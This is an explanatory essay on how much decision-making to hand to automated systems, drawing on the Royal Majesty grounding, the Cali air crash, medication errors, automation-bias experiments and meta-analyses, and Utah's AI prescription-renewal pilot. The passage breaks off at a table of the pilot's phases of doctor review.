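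According to a letter the NTSB (1997) issued after the investigation, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and doesn't account properly for drift. It chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen. The receiver could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the estimated position as wind and sea pushed the ship off its track.

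For about 33 hours, the crew could have solved the problem with an ordinary change of course. But the chart positions and the radar map both relied on the faulty GPS data, so they agreed with each other and showed the ship on track. A second receiver, using radio signals from land, gave the true position when the captain had it checked after the grounding. The officers had treated that receiver mainly as a backup, and the autopilot did not compare the two, as another NTSB letter noted.

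Evidence of the error became visible outside the bridge about two hours before the grounding. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, probably from radio towers on Nantucket that ships in the proper lane can't normally see. Later they reported blue and white water ahead. The officer on watch acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. He also told the captain that he had seen a buoy when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The crews of two fishing boats noticed the cruise ship in an area where cruise ships seldom go, and one crew tried to reach it by radio.

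Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship struck a shoal with a sandy bottom, and the hull did not crack. The same error might have done much more harm on rocks, so its severity depended partly on what the ship happened to hit.

### The crash near Cali

On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending toward Cali, Colombia, through a valley between mountains. The flight was late, and the crew accepted an offer of a more direct approach, which left them little time to prepare. They wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, found that one of the pilots entered "R", the code for Rozo on the paper chart, into the flight computer.

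The computer listed twelve beacons under R, nearest first. Rozo was not among them, because the database held it only under its full name. The pilot selected the first entry, a beacon called Romeo near Bogotá, about 132 miles from Cali. The autopilot then turned the aircraft about 90 degrees left, according to the FAA's *American Airlines Flight 965, N651AA*, and the aircraft flew east for about a minute while still descending.

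The computer offered a list and a pilot chose from it, so the level of automation for the decision was low. The airline also required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before changing course. This procedure was meant to trap errors, but the crew skipped it in their hurry.

The pilots soon realised that something was wrong, and the first officer asked where they were. But by the time they turned back toward the runway at Cali, there were mountains in between, and the aircraft was still descending. Turning back, which is how a driver undoes a wrong turn, took them toward the mountain. If they had climbed to a safe height first, the wrong turn would probably have delayed them by only a few minutes.

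The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before impact. The pilots reacted at once but left the speed brakes extended, which reduced the climb. Investigators could not determine for certain whether the aircraft would otherwise have cleared the ridge. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. According to the FAA, the accident led to a requirement for systems that compare an aircraft's position with a map of the terrain ahead. Such systems can leave the decision with the pilots and still make it safer by showing them the error sooner.

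### Medication errors, grave and mild

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016) describes a real counterpart to the tenfold insulin overdose. A doctor who rarely ordered insulin saw "U-100" in a patient's records and ordered 100 units, mistaking the concentration (100 units per millilitre) for a dose. The pharmacy's computer had no dose limit for insulin and did not prompt a pharmacist to review the order. The nurse thought the dose was rather high, but she scanned the patient's wristband and the drug, saw that everything matched the electronic record, and gave the injection.

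The nurse still felt uneasy, so she went back to the records and found that the patient had been taking 10 units before admission. She tested his blood sugar and gave him glucose, which prevented potentially serious harm. The electronic checks had compared the syringe with the order, and the order was wrong. Like the displays on the Royal Majesty, they agreed because they relied on the same faulty information. The patient's earlier dose was independent of that information, so checking it revealed the error.

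A dose limit might have stopped the order, but Patient Safety Solutions cautions that limits are difficult to set for insulin because patients' needs vary so much. At a large hospital, some patients may need 100 units, and a limit high enough to allow their doses would also have allowed this order. Comparing the order with the patient's previous dose would have exposed the tenfold jump, although patients' needs can change quickly when they are ill.

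Other errors harm the patient. The Patient Safety Authority (2024), a Pennsylvania state agency, published a sample incident report in which a nurse gave a whole vial of insulin to a patient who needed 28 units. The scan had again shown the correct dose, but it could not measure how much the nurse drew into the syringe. The patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low, and the patient had to go to intensive care.

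*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes an elderly patient who came to hospital with new seizures. The doctor ordered 300 milligrams of Dilantin, a drug that prevents seizures. A pharmacy worker typed "dil" into the computer and, after an interruption, selected diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and can slow the heart. That evening a nurse saw that the dispensing cabinet's screen did not match the handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but trusted the screen. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow pulse. The tablet was long-acting, so its effects could continue for hours, and the patient had also missed a dose of the seizure drug.

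The slip was almost the same as the one near Cali, where someone also typed a few letters and picked the wrong name from a list. heise online mentions a couple on their way to Denmark who similarly confused Puttgarden with Puttgarten in their navigation system and arrived on the wrong German island. The couple could drive on once they noticed, but the patient spent a night on the wrong drug, and the pilots had only a few minutes to understand what had happened.

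Many other medication errors are closer to the couple's detour. A program that reminds someone to take a vitamin D tablet in the morning instead of the evening does almost no harm. If it orders the wrong skin moisturiser, it may waste $20, and with the error and miss rates in the worked example, a $2 review would save 8 cents on average. A slightly wrong dose of thyroid hormone is more serious, but it usually acts over weeks, and a blood test can reveal it in time for the doctor to adjust the next prescription. However, even a modest excess can endanger someone with heart disease. Automatic prescription renewal is therefore easier to defend for some patients and drugs than for others.

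### Which properties should set the level

The most useful question for a designer is whether somebody can find and undo an error before it does serious harm. If so, people can often correct errors afterwards instead of approving decisions beforehand, and level 6 or 7 may be reasonable. This is why a navigation app can usually change its route without asking. If the harm is severe and people are unlikely to undo the error in time, a person should normally approve the decision before the system carries it out, which means level 5 at most. When there is no time for approval, as in the last 13 seconds near Cali, an automatic safeguard may be the only useful kind.

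Whether the person harmed can notice an error matters mainly if that person can also act on it. A driver can usually do both, but passengers on a ship or an aircraft depend on the crew much as a sedated patient depends on a nurse. Fishermen near Nantucket noticed the Royal Majesty's error but failed to warn the ship. The nurse who spotted the Dilantin discrepancy could have stopped the error but trusted the machine. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that an error can be corrected just because someone will notice it.

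These properties vary between decisions, so the level of automation can vary too. An app could change routes freely in a town but ask for confirmation before sending a driver down an unpaved desert road. A hospital could let a program adjust a drug's dose within a narrow range and require approval for any dose more than twice the previous one.

The weakness of this approach is that the machine may not detect that a decision is dangerous. An app with no record of a bridge's collapse will treat the road as open, and the Royal Majesty's autopilot could not detect that its position data were invalid. Nystrom recommends testing clinical tools under realistic conditions to find out when, how and where they fail, instead of relying on manufacturers' demonstrations of ordinary use. Until a tool has been tested this way, its sector is a reasonable first guide to how much autonomy to allow. A hospital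 could begin by requiring human approval for every dose, then relax the rule for drugs where errors prove mild and easy to correct.

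## Why people catch fewer errors as automation rises

The worked examples treated the miss rate as a fixed number, such as 20 or 60 percent, but it depends partly on how much of the work the machine does. A nurse who calculates a dose herself and compares it with the program's answer will probably catch more wrong doses than an equally careful nurse who only presses an approval button. If more automation raises the miss rate, a hospital that upgrades its program but still requires the nurse's approval has a weaker safeguard than before.

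### Attention, awareness and skill

When a machine takes over part of a task, people tend to turn their attention elsewhere. This is usually sensible, and freeing people for other work is often the reason for buying the machine. But it can also turn into complacency, so that nobody is monitoring the machine when it makes an error.

A nurse may also become less aware of her patient's condition. Human factors researchers use the term situation awareness for noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. It can fade even while someone is looking at the screen. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. To work out an insulin dose, a nurse has to think about the last blood sugar reading, the next meal and the previous dose, but she can approve a suggested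 dose without thinking about any of them.

Skill decays more slowly, over months or years without practice, and people need it more to take over from an automated system than to object to its decisions. A nurse who has forgotten how to calculate insulin doses might still see that 100 units is absurd for a patient who normally takes 10, but she could not calculate the right dose herself if the program broke down. A driver taking over from an automated car has the same difficulty and less time to respond.

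To correct an error, someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and then do the right thing. Suppose a reviewer manages each of these steps four times in five. She then corrects 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the machine's errors and leaves 49 percent uncorrected. If an alarm ensured she noticed every error, she would still leave 36 percent uncorrected.

### Status displays and recommendations

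In 1990, Crocoll and Coury studied the effect of imperfect automation on an air defence task in which participants had to identify and engage targets. The computer provided either information about a target's status or a recommendation about its identity, and neither was always correct. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that imperfect help hurt performance more when participants had a recommendation to follow than when they used status information to make their own decision.

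Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made a similar comparison with 27 pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. The location matters because stalls caused by ice on the wings and on the tailplane require nearly opposite recoveries.

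Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, the pilots who had them did worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, note that the pilots went wrong mainly by following the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They had independent evidence of the error, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did from their lookouts, but gave more weight to the display's recommendation.

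Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a more detailed version with a simulated battle. Participants used one of four kinds of help to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to fight it.

| Type of aid | What it displayed | Effect when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of units, with data such as distances | No significant loss of accuracy |
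| Low decision automation | All the pairings, ranked from best to worst | Sharp loss |
| Medium decision automation | The three best pairings | Sharp loss |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing | Sharp loss |

When the advice was right, all four aids made decisions more accurate. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the one that recommended the single best pairing helped most. Correct recommendations also made decisions significantly faster.

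Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to how much each aid leaves the user to do. The information aid keeps the raw data in view and doesn't rank the options, so users must judge each one themselves. With a ranked list, users don't have to make that judgment, and they may stop considering options lower down. This resembles the generation effect, because the people who coped best with bad advice were those who still had to produce a decision.

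Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo use the experiment to support their 2007 rule, but it only partly supports it. None of the three decision aids could act. They belong at roughly levels 2, 3 and 4 of the ten-level scale, below level 5, where the system acts if a person approves. Yet accuracy fell sharply with each of them. Manzey and colleagues describe the fall as greatest with the single recommendation, so a longer list may help somewhat. But the experiment gives designers a better reason to leave the options unranked than to offer three ranked options instead of one.

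People do less well with the information aid than with a recommendation when the recommendation is correct. As an invented example, suppose that a recommendation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points over plain information when it is correct and lowers it by 30 points when it is wrong. The recommendation is then better overall if it is right more than 75 percent of the time. If mistakes on the cases that fool the machine do five times as much harm as other mistakes, the threshold rises to about 94 percent. A designer would need real figures like these to choose between the two kinds of aid.

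### Why the more reliable aid misled people more

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman also varied how often the aids were right, setting them to give correct advice either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Accuracy fell particularly sharply after wrong advice when the aids were 80 percent reliable, and less when they were 60 percent reliable.

People probably catch fewer errors because they check an aid less when they have rarely seen it fail. Someone who finds an aid wrong in four cases out of ten soon learns to examine every recommendation. When an aid is wrong in two cases out of ten, accepting its advice is usually right and saves effort, so the user checks less and is more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. If an aid is wrong only once in 10,000 cases, many users would never knowingly see an error.

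This doesn't make the 80 percent aid worse overall, since it was wrong half as often. It would lead to more uncaught errors only if it more than doubled the miss rate. The miss rate also can't exceed 100 percent. If reviewers miss 20 percent of one machine's errors, a machine that makes less than a fifth as many errors will leave fewer uncaught, even if the reviewers stop checking entirely. A hospital should still want the better machine, but it can't assume that a reviewer who caught 80 percent of the old machine's errors will catch 80 percent of the new one's.

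### People who looked and still missed the error

Manzey and colleagues studied what people do before they accept a wrong recommendation. They had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a part such as an oxygen valve broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair while keeping the air breathable. The study split the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the third had one that also recommended actions. The fourth had an aid that diagnosed the fault and carried out the whole plan once the student confirmed it.

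The students trained for several hours on one day and did the experiment on another, in five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks, and the three groups had their aids in the middle three. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

| Group | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Share |
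|---|---|---|
| Aid diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 | 43% |
| Aid also recommended actions | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Aid also carried out the actions | 5 of 14 | 36% |

Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Having an aid therefore made this error far more likely, but a higher degree of automation did not clearly increase the likelihood further. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect from more automation. With 14 people in each group, if 5 in one group followed the wrong diagnosis, at least 12 in another would have had to do so for a standard exact test to find a significant difference.

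Students with the most automated aid responded to faults in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 in the other two aided groups. They also immediately got better at a side task, recording carbon dioxide levels on time, so their attention had apparently shifted away from the faults. They checked simple faults as thoroughly as the others did, but with the most complex faults they tended to skip the extra steps needed to tell two possible diagnoses apart.

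However, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so too little checking does not explain most of the misses. These 11 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and no more than they had spent when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. This is a problem for hospitals that monitor reviewers by recording whether they opened the patient's chart, because a similar record would have shown a complete check for all 11 students.

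Seeing an automated aid fail seems to help people catch its errors. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier studies with a similar task, in which between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. In a second experiment in the 2012 paper, a failure affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice. Trainers could expose reviewers to some wrong recommendations in a simulator before they encounter one on a ward.

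The aids misled many students but still reduced the total number of wrong diagnoses. Students without an aid got about 9 percent of ordinary faults wrong. Students with one were almost always right on the 18 faults it diagnosed correctly and wrong 43 percent of the time on the one it misdiagnosed, an error rate of roughly 2 percent across all 19. If students kept missing 43 percent of the aid's errors, it would have had to be wrong in about one case in five before they did better without it. Counting only the cases where the aid was wrong would make it look harmful.

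### The 2014 meta-analysis

Results from separate experiments are hard to compare because teams measure different things, such as accuracy in a battle or how long a pilot takes to react. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, which predicts that more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails.

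Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed with them, counting two systems as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the systems pair by pair. Tau is 1 if every pair has the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair has the opposite order, and 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree. They then averaged tau across the experiments.

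| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −.242 |

As predicted, people with more automation performed better in routine use and mostly felt less burdened, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse after the automation broke down. The improvement in routine performance is the best supported of these results, with only one of the 16 experiments showing the opposite.

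The evidence on breakdowns is much weaker. Of the nine experiments, five found that more automation made performance worse, three found essentially no relation and one found an improvement. Onnasch and colleagues also tested only for an effect in the direction they had predicted, which gave a p-value of .031. Testing for an effect in either direction would have given about .06, just above the usual threshold of .05. The average is therefore reasonable evidence that the problem exists, but only a weak guide to how common it is.

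Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the space capsule experiment, the students with the most automated aid did slightly worse when they returned to manual work, while the other two aided groups improved. That single difference gives a tau of −.82 after the correction for ties, and tau would have been the same if those students had done much worse. A designer can't convert −.337 into a number of accidents or use it as a miss rate.

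The breakdown figure (−.337) comes from experiments in which the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task themselves, so it applies to people taking over from a failed system. The situation awareness figure (−.294) better fits a nurse who reviews and approves the system's advice, because Onnasch and colleagues counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. But that figure is an average that also includes questionnaires and direct tests of what people knew.

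### The boundary between analysis and choice

Onnasch and colleagues' most striking result came from six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. The average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine chooses what to do for them, and they again cite the generation effect as the probable reason.

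The evidence for the −.90 is thin, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch carried out both. In one of them, the space capsule experiment, students whose aid recommended actions did as well after the breakdown as students whose aid only diagnosed faults. Performance declined only when the aid also carried out the actions. The boundary in that experiment is therefore one stage later than in the meta-analysis.

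The experiments on wrong advice are better evidence for a boundary between information and recommendations. Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues all found, in three different tasks, that wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information. The space capsule experiment showed no such difference, but even its least automated aid gave a complete diagnosis. A student who accepts that a particular valve is blocked has little left to decide, so a confident diagnosis may influence people much as a recommendation does. The important distinction for a designer may be whether the person still has to draw a conclusion from the data.

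Onnasch and colleagues also questioned the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best. They found no threshold below which designers could add automation without worsening performance after a failure. Each increase seemed to add some risk. They recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over from the machine is a serious concern. This is compatible with the 2007 rule for lethal and safety decisions but weaker, because they present human involvement as one side of a trade-off.

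### Whether the results apply to experts

Most of the participants in these experiments were students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone else, and that in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots, and another study tested air traffic controllers. Of the four, only the controller study measured performance after a breakdown, so it is the only experiment in the average of −.337 in which experts did something like their own job. It found no effect of automation on that or any other measure, so it counted as zero in the average.

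Experts might behave differently from the students in laboratory experiments. A controller with 15 years of practice will not lose the skill in an afternoon, and may have seen enough equipment fail to remain suspicious. But a two-hour experiment is also too short to show the complacency that develops over years of uneventful work, or the gradual loss of a skill such as calculating a dose. Laboratory studies could therefore exaggerate some of the risks and miss others.

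In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling a failure, nor did it reduce their workload. It improved their situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

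Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections. The most important is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system that guided the crews through the plant's procedures kept working. A working aid might be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to make the aid disappear or recommend the wrong step.

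Their objection to the awareness measure is also strong. Operators had to say which readings were important at a given moment, but not what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the failure. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed this too readily.

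In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. In 2024 they returned to what counts as an automation failure, using several airline accidents to show how complicated real failures are. This bears on the first objection because much automation depends on sensors and other equipment that can break while the software works as designed, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

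Wickens and colleagues are right on the narrow point that a study in which the aid never misleads anyone can't show whether experts would catch a misleading aid. But they don't provide the missing evidence from experts, and they accept that the question is still open. The laboratory results give someone setting a limit on a medical or military system good reason to expect trouble, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much.

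### Whether levels are a useful guide to design

David Kaber, who took part in several of the experiments in the meta-analysis, has criticised the research on different grounds, noting that experiments on levels of automation give inconsistent results. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) repeats his earlier argument that designers need descriptions of how people respond to each level. A level describes how the designer has divided the work, but not whether a tired nurse will read the screen. Kaber wanted to keep the levels and make them more detailed.

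In their 2018 reply, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They suggested that the concept of levels of automation might itself be faulty and that researchers should consider abandoning it. They cited a report for the FAA, which found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and then dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations don't form a single scale. One of the two also attended a meeting of oil-drilling engineers where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

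In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could each address some of Kaber's concerns. However, EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes Thomas Sheridan, who helped create the original scale, as arguing that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable, and that designers will still rely largely on experience and trial and error.

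These criticisms make the levels less useful for predicting errors, but do less harm to their use in describing systems. It is still useful to know that a pump gives a drug unless someone objects. But level 5 has no single miss rate, because the share of errors people miss depends on the task, the display, the reviewer's training and how often the machine is wrong.

### Whether people check more when lives are at stake

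The laboratory experiments can't show whether people check more carefully when the stakes are higher. The space capsule, battle and icing experiments varied the kind of help people received and how often it was right, but not the harm an error could do. The students supervising the space capsule were paid €70 each, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. A reviewer who weighed the consequences would check more carefully when an error could kill someone. If people did this reliably, the miss rate would be lower where errors do the most harm, and the laboratory results would exaggerate the danger.

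There is some evidence that people become more careful when a machine has more power. In 2002 Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. Participants with the second aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses and did better when the automation later failed completely. However, Manzey and colleagues warn that the result is hard to interpret, because of practice effects and because the second aid's fixed veto period put participants under different time pressure. They may have checked more because they feared what the machine would do, or because they had nothing else to do until the veto period ended.

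Greater care would also not remove every cause of error. The 11 students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis had already made the effort that higher stakes are supposed to encourage. Students also checked less thoroughly when checking was harder. Across the three aided groups, they completed about 98 percent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the most complex. If dangerous decisions tend to need complicated checks, as they often do in medicine, this drop in checking would work against the effect of higher stakes.

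A reviewer's sense of danger depends on how likely an error seems as well as how bad it would be. A nurse may know that a tenfold dose of insulin can kill, but after 5,000 correct recommendations she has little reason to suspect that the next one is ten times too high. The officers of the Royal Majesty were responsible for a whole ship and still trusted the GPS. Such accidents can't show how often high stakes make people careful, because the errors people catch seldom lead to an investigation.

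A hospital could test whether nurses catch dangerous errors more often than harmless ones by mixing wrong recommendations of varying severity into a simulated normal shift and counting how many of each kind the nurses stop. If they stop 90 percent of the potentially fatal doses and 50 percent of the harmless ones, the average miss rate would overstate how often they miss the potentially fatal ones. If they stop half of both, the hospital would need another way to make the potentially fatal ones stand out.

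## Medication decisions from alerts to autonomous prescribing

Software already helps people prescribe and give drugs at nearly every level of automation, from warnings that a doctor can dismiss to pumps that dose a sleeping patient. In medicine, researchers have also deliberately given trained people wrong advice and counted how many followed it.

### One prescription at rising levels of automation

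An 82-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Her doctor wants to prescribe apixaban, a blood thinner. The usual dose is 5 milligrams twice a day, but patients should get half that if they meet two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, or having raised creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys. She weighs 64 kilograms and her kidneys are healthy, so she needs the full dose. Too much could make her bleed dangerously, and too little could leave her unprotected against a stroke.

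With an alert system, the doctor chooses the drug and the dose, and the program compares the order with the patient's records. If the patient already takes ibuprofen and both drugs raise the risk of bleeding, an alert appears. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and a pharmacist can still object. But if the patient buys ibuprofen at a supermarket, the records may not list it, and the first sign of the error could be a bleed weeks later. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a 2006 review in which prescribers overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts, and notes that checks for drug interactions and allergies produce too many false warnings.

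At level 4, the program recommends a dose calculated from the patient's age, weight and creatinine. The doctor and the pharmacist can both still stop a mistake. However, if the recorded weight is five years old, the recommendation will look reasonable on the screen, and someone who has just seen the patient is most likely to notice the problem.

A pre-filled order is level 5 because the form opens with a dose already entered, such as 5 milligrams, and the program sends the order to the pharmacy once the doctor signs. The dose may come from the patient's records or may just be the most common one. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* lists reliance on unsuitable default doses among the possible sources of error in electronic prescribing. The pharmacist who receives the order can't tell whether the doctor considered the dose.

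A year later the prescription has run out, and the woman asks a program to renew it without a doctor. She now weighs 57 kilograms, so she meets two of the conditions and should get the lower dose. The program checks the label on her bottle and the pharmacy's records, which both show 5 milligrams because they come from the same old prescription. Unless the program asks about her weight or she mentions it, only the pharmacist can catch the error, probably with no more information than the program had. She might take the wrong dose for months before she bleeds, if she ever does.

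In closed-loop dosing, a sensor monitors the patient, a program chooses the dose and a pump delivers it, with nobody approving each step. This is available for insulin, where an error can show up in the next few sensor readings, but not for apixaban, partly because no wearable sensor tracks that drug's effect.

### What wrong alerts do to prescribers

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when the alerts are wrong. The participants were 120 medical students in Australia, all in the last two years of their degrees and soon to prescribe as junior doctors. Each student worked through nine invented cases, using a simulated prescribing system to order three or eight drugs per patient. Every case included one drug that the patient should not have been given under any circumstances. A pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially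 lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

In three of the cases the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three it gave correct alerts. In the remaining three it failed to warn about the dangerous drug and gave a false warning about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

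Lyell and colleagues counted failing to detect the dangerous drug as an omission error and leaving out the safe one as a commission error.

| Decision support | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors. But when the system failed to warn students about a dangerous drug, they caught fewer than a quarter of these errors, compared with about half when they had no system. They apparently treated the lack of an alert as evidence that the drug was safe. Most also dropped a drug the patient needed because of a false alert, although the reference would have shown that it was safe.

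The alerts could still be worth having. If both kinds of mistake count equally, students made about 0.57 mistakes per case without support, 0.14 with correct support and 1.42 with incorrect support. In cases like these, the system would reduce the total if it was right more than about two-thirds of the time. Even if students had followed it blindly whenever it was wrong, that threshold would rise only to 77 percent. However, every case in the experiment contained a dangerous error, and most real prescriptions don't, so false alerts would matter more in practice.

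Interruptions and longer cases did not significantly change how often wrong decision support misled the students. The longer cases were hardly more difficult even without alerts, so the experiment is a weak test of whether complexity matters. The students also had little prescribing experience, and no patient could be hurt. An experienced doctor would probably catch more of the errors unaided, but might have less patience for looking things up.

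In a follow-up, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera examined how much the students used the drug reference. Students checked less when they had decision support, and those who made errors had checked less than those who did not. Insufficient checking therefore probably explains more of the errors here than in the space capsule experiment. If a hospital adds alerts as a second check on its doctors, the doctors may check less themselves.

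### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

An alert usually concerns a single drug, while a large language model such as ChatGPT can propose a diagnosis and a treatment and give persuasive reasons for both. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

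Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3 percent. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 23 points in each of those cases. The training evidently did not protect the doctors fully. All of them had been trained and all worked with ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the training helped or whether they would have done better without ChatGPT.

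*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI system across about 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. The system ran in the background and warned clinicians about possible mistakes after they had made their own decisions. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the system made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. But the share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. This may be because most of the errors were minor or because the study was too small to detect an improvement in health.

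### Prescription renewals in Utah

In all of these studies a clinician still made the decision. Utah has gone further by letting an AI system renew prescriptions, under a plan that phases out doctors' prior approval. The system belongs to Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. Utah can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, and it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The service opened to patients in January 2026 and, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), costs $4 per renewal.

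The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how an AI program renews prescriptions. The patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The program then looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, and passes the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It asks her why she takes the drug, how well it works, what side effects, allergies and new illnesses she has, and what else she takes. If her answers fit the guidelines, the program can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot change the dose or start a new drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI.

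Asking the patient why she takes the drug is a useful safeguard because her answer doesn't come from the earlier prescription. In the case of the patient who received diltiazem instead of Dilantin, the label and the database would both have repeated the error. A patient who says she takes diltiazem for seizures gives the program independent evidence that something is wrong.

About 190 drugs were eligible at first, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Insulin is therefore excluded. But the list still included some drugs for which laboratory tests matter, such as metformin, for which kidney tests are relevant according to the same memorandum, and chlorthalidone,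 a blood pressure drug for which the office now wants a recent blood test on file. It also included apixaban.

Under the agreement, doctors review less as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | 5 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 7 |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards | 7 |

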